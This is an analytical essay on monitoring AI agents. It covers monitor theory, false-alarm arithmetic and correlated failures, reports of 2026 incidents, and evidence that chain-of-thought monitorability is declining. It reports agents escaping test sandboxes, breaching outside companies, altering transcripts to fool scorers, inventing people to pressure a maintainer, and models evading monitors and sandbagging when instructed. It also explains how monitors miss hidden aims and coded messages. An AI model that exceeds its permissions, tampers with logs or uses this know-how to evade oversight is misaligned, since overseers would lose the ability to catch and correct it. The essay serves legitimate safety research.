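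A monitor that reads a model's activations could still miss a hidden aim. Schneider's theorem allows anything to count as a step, so a run can include activations, and a monitor can enforce a rule such as "halt if the probe's score passes 0.9". But this rule only restricts scores, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a low score means there is no hidden aim. An aim that affects nothing until the trigger phrase arrives might leave nothing in the activations for a probe to find before then.

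A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. If a company promises to answer every client within two days, a monitor can detect when a deadline is missed, but halting the agent would not prevent the violation because time would still pass. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theorem to cover such cases by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The company's monitor cannot prevent a client from forwarding an email, for example, and may not be able to observe it either.

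| Rule for the office agent | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the agent? |
|---|---|
| Never email this file outside | Yes, if it recognises every way of doing so |
| No outside email after opening a personnel record | Yes, but it also blocks harmless email |
| Every client gets a reply within two days | No, because halting the agent does not stop the clock |
| Every client gets a reply eventually | No, because a late reply could still arrive |
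| Leaks nothing through its choice of words | No, because it depends on runs that did not happen |
| Has no hidden aim | No, for the same reason |

Later researchers showed that more powerful monitors can enforce some further rules. For example, a monitor that can delay actions could hold each invoice until a matching entry appeared in the accounts. This would not help with the last two rows of the table, where the monitor lacks information about other runs.

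The theorem concerns perfect enforcement, so it does not rule out a monitor that catches many leaks and misses others. A language model that reads outgoing mail might well notice odd changes of greeting, and its usefulness would depend on how often it is wrong.

### A thousand false alarms for each real catch

Take a monitor that detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These invented figures sound very good. If one action in a million is harmful, a billion actions would produce roughly the following:

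| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful actions | 950 | 50 |
| About 1 billion harmless actions | About 1 million | About 999 million |

For each real catch there are about 1,050 false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common. In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

P(an alarm is real) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*),

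which is about 0.1% here. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change it. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

A company running one office agent can tolerate these false alarms. At 5,000 messages a day, the monitor would raise about five, and the agent would cause one real leak every 200 days on average. A reviewer could check five alarms in under half an hour, but after dismissing several hundred in a row, they might dismiss the real one too.

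At the scale of a large developer, people cannot check all of a monitor's alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion actions a day, it would raise a million false alarms, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 10,000 people working full-time. This scale is realistic, since Goodfire notes that an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At the same rate, a monitor would have wrongly flagged 481,000 of them.

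The same monitor would work very well on common misbehaviour. Goodfire found that three leading open models cheated in 50 to 96% of their runs on three benchmarks. If half of all runs involved cheating, about 99.9% of this monitor's alarms would be real. But a monitor that detects common cheating this well could still produce mostly false alarms when used to look for something rare, such as an attempt to steal data.

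Developers can reduce the false alarms by having a second monitor check everything the first one flags. If the second has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 900 of the 950 real catches will remain, along with only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. Nearly half the remaining alarms will then be real, but the number of missed harmful actions will rise from 50 to nearly 100. If both monitors tend to flag the same harmless actions, however, the second will remove few of the false alarms.

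### Monitors that fail together

To reduce misses instead, a developer can run two monitors on everything and act if either raises an alarm. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. This is right only if the misses are independent. What matters is how often the second monitor fails on the actions that the first has already missed:

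| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Share of harmful actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (they fail together) | 10% |

Adding monitors helps only if they don't all miss the same actions. If each monitor misses 10% of the actions it should catch, ten monitors that miss the same ones still miss 10%. Two monitors that fail independently would miss 1%, and a pair could do better than that if somebody designed the second monitor to catch what the first one misses.

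There are good reasons to expect shared failures. monika_j and Hobbhahn observe that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may have learned from much of the same data as the agent and may share its mistakes about what is harmful. Anyone who poisoned that data could have affected both. Two monitors made from the same model with different instructions are even less likely to be independent.

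Monitors that use different evidence should share fewer failures. A rule that blocks access to a folder can fail because somebody set the wrong permission, which has nothing to do with how a language model interprets an email. Goodfire found that probes caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors missed, which suggests that these two kinds of monitor fail on somewhat different cases. The result does not show how close to independent their failures are.

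To measure the overlap, a developer needs examples of harmful actions that the first monitor missed, which are hard to collect. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, uses red teams (people who play the attacker), and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are a biased sample because they include only what somebody eventually noticed, and simulated attacks are limited to what somebody thought of. Auditing unflagged traffic avoids both problems, but misses are extremely rare. In the example of a billion actions, the single monitor let through 50 harmful ones, or about one in 20 million. By the rule of three, auditors would have to examine about 60 million unflagged actions and find no harmful ones to show that the rate is no higher than that.

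The detection rate is usually the least certain number in a monitoring system, and everything else depends on it. METR argues that better measurements of this kind could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs and what type.

### What a quiet log supports

Suppose the office agent has worked for a year and its log shows no confirmed disclosure. At the false-alarm rate above, the monitor would have flagged about 1,800 of the year's 1.8 million messages, and people would have decided that none of them was a disclosure. The log is therefore evidence that no disclosure occurred only if those people were right.

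If they were, the log supports a real conclusion. After *n* messages without a confirmed disclosure, the 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate is about 3/(*dn*), where *d* is the share of disclosures that the monitor catches. This is the rule of three with an allowance for misses. The bound depends on the kind of disclosure, as some invented detection rates show:

| Kind of disclosure | Detection rate | 95% upper bound after a year |
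|---|---|---|
| Attaching the file | 95% | 1.7 per million messages |
| Describing its contents in other words | 50% | 3.3 per million messages |
| A code in the choice of greeting | 0% | None |

The first two bounds are better evidence than most tests can provide. The messages came from real clients, so nobody has to assume that the test inputs resembled real use. The model also had less reason to treat the situation as a test. These are strong reasons to monitor a model even when it has passed every evaluation. But as the last row shows, a monitor that cannot recognise a leak provides no evidence about it, however long it runs.

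monika_j and Hobbhahn's first three claims are a fair summary of what a quiet log needs behind it. The monitors must cover every setting, they must be able to detect the misbehaviour in question, and people must have grounds to trust them. Without support for all of these, no alarms could simply mean that nobody was watching the right thing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, makes a similar concession about its own favoured method: like every known way of overseeing AI, it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed.

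With that support, the company could honestly say that over the past year, with this version of the model, these tools and these clients, the agent's rate of attaching the record was probably below two per million messages, and its rate of describing the contents in other words was probably below four per million. It could not say that the model is secure, because the log doesn't record how the agent would respond to an attacker who has never written to the company or to a trigger phrase that nobody has sent.

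Like a test result, the bound no longer holds once the developer updates the weights. It also no longer holds if the agent's job changes. For example, if the company connects the agent to its payroll system, the existing log contains no run in which the agent could have disclosed a salary.

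## How has monitoring done in real incidents?

Monitoring did poorly in the serious incidents of 2026 that developers and the UK government have made public. In most of them, the agents' actions and reasoning were logged, but the logs were not being monitored at the time. In the best-known case, alarms also went off beforehand, and staff let the work continue or restarted it too soon.

### What the agents were doing

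OpenAI's technical report on the July breach of Hugging Face came out on August 26. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied on a sealed test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

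Some of the tasks may be impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They all downloaded software packages from one shared server, and they found they could use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared on the same day, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. They used login credentials left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own code on 41 of the processes that serve its datasets and to copy four private code repositories.

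The two reports disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for the answers to the test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Both had access to the agents' written reasoning, so motives can be disputed even when there is a detailed log.

### The warnings at OpenAI

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
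|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged network scanning | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the board, and let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert after the package server crashed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
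| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to shut down the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, and they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on July 11. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That is fair, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

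The monitoring tool worked on June 27, and people traced the alert to its source two weeks before the breach. But on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

OpenAI's report mentions no alert about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut the agents off on July 13. It used AI-assisted detection, according to Rescana's *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline*. The July 19 alert at OpenAI concerned a separate intrusion. Staff connected the two only when they found stolen credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

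OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised that alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool's sensors, which might have helped them interfere with the tool while people were still investigating its alert.

### An alarm more than a day early

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. Before the incident, the company had mostly used such monitors on its internal coding agents, and not on research runs like these.

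This claim about what would have happened was made in hindsight, but it is plausible. The agents had been reaching the internet for three days before they got into Hugging Face, and they were very open about what they were doing. One of them wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. Even a simple monitor could have detected these signs.

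The claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitor will perform in future incidents, because OpenAI revised its monitoring after this incident and the revised version should at least catch it. The report also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because milder cheating is common in OpenAI's training runs. METR did not check the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation. A stronger test would use a monitor finalised in advance, run it on incidents that its builders had not seen, and report how often it also flagged ordinary work.

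The same goes for OpenAI's result with auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried.

Paging someone also does not guarantee that the agents will be stopped, as June 27 showed. OpenAI has therefore changed what people must do as well as what the monitor reads. They are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

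### Records that the agents had altered

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. They found that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts.

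METR could not rule out more skilful alterations, which would be harder to find. It argues that agents progressing from crude tests to a perfect forgery would probably have left some intermediate cases, and it found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how well the search finds such cases, and METR's automated search missed several alterations that its researchers knew about.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

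A log is strong evidence about an agent only if the agent cannot change it. When that is in doubt, investigators need a second record to compare it with. METR used the agents' message board. It picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' workspaces had wiped recent history. Hugging Face had its own records, and published a very detailed technical timeline on July 28, which Willison (2026) describes. A victim's records are a useful check, though agents with administrator access to the victim's systems might have been able to change some of those too.

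The investigators also had to trust an AI model to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice any deliberate lies, but was not confident that it would have.

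### Internals that nobody read

METR could not access the research model behind about 95% of the agents, even to ask it questions, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The company had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. This makes sense as a safety measure, but it limited the investigation to what the agents had done and written. Henry's evidence that nobody examined model internals is that neither report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

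The activations may be recoverable. Anyone with the weights and an old transcript could recompute them by running the transcript through the model, though small rounding differences and any gaps in the transcript would make the results inexact. OpenAI has kept the weights in restricted storage.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For the July breach, METR had much of this but did not have access to the main model.

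### Incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI

| Incident | When it began | What brought it to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI | July 11 | An alert about another intrusion, then matching credentials | 9 days |
| Three incidents, Anthropic | April, for the earliest | A search of old transcripts | About 3 months |
| A fourth incident, Anthropic | January | Gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
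| Attempted attacks during UK AISI tests | July 25 | General network monitoring | 3 days |

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days of starting. In each, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

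Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

Nobody was monitoring the test logs in real time. A monitor would have had plenty of evidence to flag, because Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, before it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

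Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search for incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find transcripts with possible internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but finding four out of four is a small test of the search. A method that misses half of incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search.

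The UK incident was discovered much faster. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

UK AISI's security team noticed the agent's activity because it was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI took more than five hours to start stopping its tests on July 19. But the agent had already been active for up to three days, and the alert depended on the agent using Tor. UK AISI had given the agent internet access on purpose and had no monitor designed to follow the exercise as it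 ran. It is adding real-time monitoring, tightening its network controls and checking that each task is solvable.

Anthropic describes its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had previously neglected to monitor evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A classifier now reads a model's actions during internal cyber tests. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to monitor models' reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false.

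In the same post, Anthropic said it was using white-box methods to investigate whether its models had worked out that they were on the real internet. It was inspecting their internal states as well as rerunning them in altered versions of the tests. Its September assessment identified what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Both problems are visible in the transcripts, so finding them does not by itself show that inspecting internal states helped. Internal evidence would add most where a model writes that everything is simulated but may have registered that it is not.

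### Smaller incidents in ordinary work

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, gives the false police tip and some visa forms as examples. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects.

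These cases are hard for monitoring to detect because they did not look like attacks. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. A monitor designed to detect escapes from a sealed environment is unlikely to flag an agent for filling in a form on a website it was allowed to visit. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring measures.

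### Monitoring in routine use

Developers also monitor agents doing everyday work. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists automatic after-the-fact reviews of Claude Code sessions, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and employees noticing something odd. An April correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that the company had tested one key component of its monitoring system against simulated attacks, not the whole system.

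Monitoring during training has had some clear successes. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, a sign that it was learning to please the grader. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In the spring, the company paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions.

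But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Reviewers were struggling to keep up because Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than its systems could check them.

Monitoring has gaps inside the companies too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August report, lists a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools.

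### Failures of monitoring and failures to monitor

According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany said the Hugging Face breach had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replies that monitoring was not running, so it did not fail. This is true of the chain-of-thought monitor, but OpenAI's security monitoring was running and raised two alarms before the breach.

Most of the delays in these incidents came from gaps in monitoring. Nobody was reading the reasoning of OpenAI's research agents or watching Anthropic's outside tests as they ran, and UK AISI had only general network monitoring. Wider coverage can fix this without any scientific advance. With the June 27 alert and the dismissed training flags, the monitors worked but the response was misjudged. Those failures call for clearer rules about when to stop.

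Fewer known cases involve a monitor that had the relevant evidence and missed the problem. METR's search for altered transcripts is one. Anthropic's first search is a less clear case, because it never examined the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. But the small number of known misses is weak evidence that the monitors work well, since most of them were not running on the agents that misbehaved.

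The agents were also fairly easy to notice. They scanned networks, crashed a server and sent data through Tor. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. The agent in the UK test came closer to deception. When somebody publicly questioned its malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

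## Will models stay open to monitoring?

Models will probably become harder to monitor unless developers work to prevent it, and measurements from 2026 suggest this has already begun. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote down much of what they were doing in plain English. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September, writes down less of its reasoning and has far more control over what it writes.

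### Text as working memory

A transformer chooses each token by passing activations through its layers once, from first to last. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but information only moves to higher layers. The model can return a finished result to the first layer only by outputting it as a token, which is then read back in as input.

Suppose a model has 64 layers, like Qwen3-32B, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The model can do 64 steps without writing anything. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes at least 16 passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least 15 tokens along the way. A long problem usually needs many more, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

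Korbak and colleagues build on this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the joint paper from July 2025. They argue that on a hard enough task, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so anyone who reads the text is reading part of the computation. On easier tasks, the model could manage without the text, so a monitor depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning. In the subtitle, they call this opportunity for monitoring "fragile".

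Schulz (2025) turned the idea into a plan for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would have to show that the model has no dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that monitors can detect any dangerous ability it gains by writing. For the office agent, this might cover a complicated scheme, such as leaking the personnel record over several weeks in pieces too small to notice, but not attaching the record to an email, which takes so little thought that the agent needn't write out its reasoning. The company would have to catch that by watching what the agent does.

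The plan also works only if people can read the notes, which the argument about layers does not guarantee. Schulz describes three ways a model's text could stop making sense to people. The wording could drift from ordinary language, the model could hide its reasoning inside text about something else (steganography), or the reasoning could be too alien to follow. A separate threat is "neuralese", in which a model carries its reasoning forward as numbers without turning it into words.

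### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from late 2025, introduced three kinds of test. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did.

| Kind of test | Set-up | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change something, for example by adding a hint | Did the change influence the answer? |
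| Process | The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that needs a certain theorem | Which steps did the model take? |
| Outcome | Researchers can check a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats | Does the result have that property? |

The researchers already know the right answers, so they can count the monitor's mistakes. Their main score, called g-mean², is

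(share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it passes).

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Tossing a coin scores 0.25 on average, and a monitor that gets 90% of each kind of case right scores 0.81. Counting correct answers would be misleading, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would score highly whenever misbehaviour was rare.

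OpenAI found that models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer, and that monitors did far worse when they could not see the chain of thought. A monitorability score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a low score can mean that the monitor is weak.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This was reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

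Six months later, the finding was out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. UK AISI ran its own version and also tested how well the model did mathematics without written reasoning.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
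|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed instructions about its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5, an earlier model, scored only 1.7% on the first measurement. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 debated the odd instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, and still answered correctly. It could probably recall the answer without reasoning, so the example is not evidence of hidden thought. But the chain of thought didn't show how Astra reached its answer.

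The time horizon in the last row is the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves about half the time. It grew more than eightfold. UK AISI warns that the figure may be too high if some of the competition problems were in Astra's training data. UK AISI also had limited time, did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and draws no conclusion about how monitorable the model is overall.

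OpenAI measured monitorability directly and found that, when nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but remained in two sets of tests. In one, a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers to health questions, but its written reasoning made the answers look like independent conclusions.

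Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint that had influenced them. But some of it came from a test in which both models smuggled out confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully, which isn't reassuring. Monitors with access to everything, the kind OpenAI uses in production, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

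When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it succeeded more often than Sol had, especially at deliberately underperforming on tests without getting caught.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task needs inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, says the claim that Astra can't hide reasoning this way is unjustified. The objection has some merit, since failing to elicit an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it. Even if OpenAI is right, more kinds of misbehaviour can now evade monitoring. A model that can solve, without writing out its reasoning, problems that take a person half an hour needs written reasoning for fewer kinds of misbehaviour than a model limited to problems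 that take less than four minutes.

### Why it happened

OpenAI does not yet know the cause. Astra's control over its reasoning grew more during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful answers, than earlier models' control did. It grew as Astra got better at working without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible.

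Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* cites a different explanation from The Information, which reported that a new technique for improving performance might also have made the model's thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and says it did not intend the model to write less. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor.

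If OpenAI's account is right, it is the more worrying of the two. A more capable model may need fewer notes, and developers would find it much harder to give up making models more capable than to drop a technique.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested the model was less likely than Sol to misbehave. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which had just become less informative. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

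Such a large difference seems unlikely, and tests that check what the model did support the same conclusion. In simulated workplaces where agents weren't told when to ask permission, the share of tasks with a harmful outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Astra is probably better behaved, but the simulation can't establish by how much, and future models will be harder to compare this way if their reasoning becomes even sparser.

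### Anthropic's models

Anthropic is also concerned that its models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which was one of Lindsey's reasons for changing the interpretability team's direction in December. In April, Anthropic had already included opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the abilities it considered in a risk assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which covers evasive abilities and control over the chain of thought. These subjects also concern ordinary customers, because anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

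Training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor without behaving better, so developers try to hide the chain of thought from whatever grades the model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic failed to do this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It was at least the second such accident at the company.

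After the accident, a clean chain of thought could mean either that the model had no bad intention or that training had discouraged it from writing one down. Redwood Research therefore puts much less trust in that model's reasoning, although the accident does not prove that the model learned to hide anything. Astra's reasoning became less informative even though OpenAI believes it avoided direct pressure of this kind, which suggests that avoiding such accidents is necessary but may not be enough.

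### What the experts expected

Four months before Astra's release, *Loss of Oversight* warned that this sort of decline was likely. For it, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit groups and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They examined five sources of evidence about a model and found more than twenty ways these could degrade. The table gives an example for each source.

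| Source of evidence | Why it works today | How it could degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Models have a limited ability to game tests | Models recognise tests more often and adjust |
| Chain of thought | Models reason in readable text | Reasoning moves into hidden internal states |
| Activations and circuits | People can interpret many internal representations | Models come to rely on concepts that people don't have |
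| Memory | Systems store notes and exchange messages in text | Systems store lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights in use |
| Honesty training | Models can learn to report on themselves | They are honest only in situations like the training |

Taylor and colleagues rated each pathway by how likely it is to occur before AI fully automates AI research, and by how much damage it would do. They gave the worst rating only to changes that would badly compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, singles out reasoning in hidden internal states as a change that would severely weaken current monitoring.

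The experts disagreed about whether designs that pass lists of activations from one step to the next, instead of tokens, will become standard. Developers have an obvious incentive to build them, because such a model could in principle carry far more information between steps. A token carries about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 activations stored at 16 bits each has room for 80,000, though nobody knows how much of that space a model could use well. If these designs become standard, the argument about working memory fails completely, because the model no longer has to write anything down.

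They also disagreed about how much weight developers should give good behaviour in honeypots when deciding whether to release a model. Another dispute was whether developers can prevent harm by watching actions and blocking, undoing or redoing the suspicious ones. If they can, being able to read a model's reasoning matters less, but otherwise they need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is trustworthy.

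Taylor and colleagues call monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight. It works best when a harmful action looks harmful, and such actions will remain visible however little a model writes. If the office agent emails out the personnel record, a monitor can read the email. But if the company asks the agent to review its own security settings and the agent doesn't report a serious hole, the log would be the same whether the agent overlooked the hole or chose not to mention it. OpenAI makes the same point about safety research, where poor work alone can't show whether the model was trying.

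Tools that read activations might in principle distinguish these cases, but Taylor and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Losing readable reasoning would also make these tools harder to develop, because researchers would have less text to compare the tools' readings with.

Some of the decline could go unnoticed, since developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Astra is a partial exception because OpenAI measured the drop, published it and let UK AISI test the model. Outsiders still have less information than OpenAI does. UK AISI found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning given to users were missing for up to 80% of the reasoning in long simulated cyber tasks, which could undermine any outside monitor that relies on them.

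### How monitoring could hold up

UK AISI concludes in its summary that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, and that developers could still gain from using them more widely. The 2026 incidents support wider use, since most of the agents that misbehaved had no monitor reading their reasoning. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both internally and for customers, checking its actions as well as its reasoning.

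Developers can also keep reasoning in text by avoiding hidden-state reasoning, storing agents' memories as notes that people can read, and having agents message each other in ordinary language. An easier step may be to have models reason at greater length, since in OpenAI's results most of Astra's lost monitorability returned when it wrote more. This would take more computing time, and it would help only if the extra text reflected what the model was computing. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

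These choices get harder to defend if a rival's less readable model is cheaper or better. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing possible concrete standards with outside organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of the company's research. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card does not give the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra is close to it.

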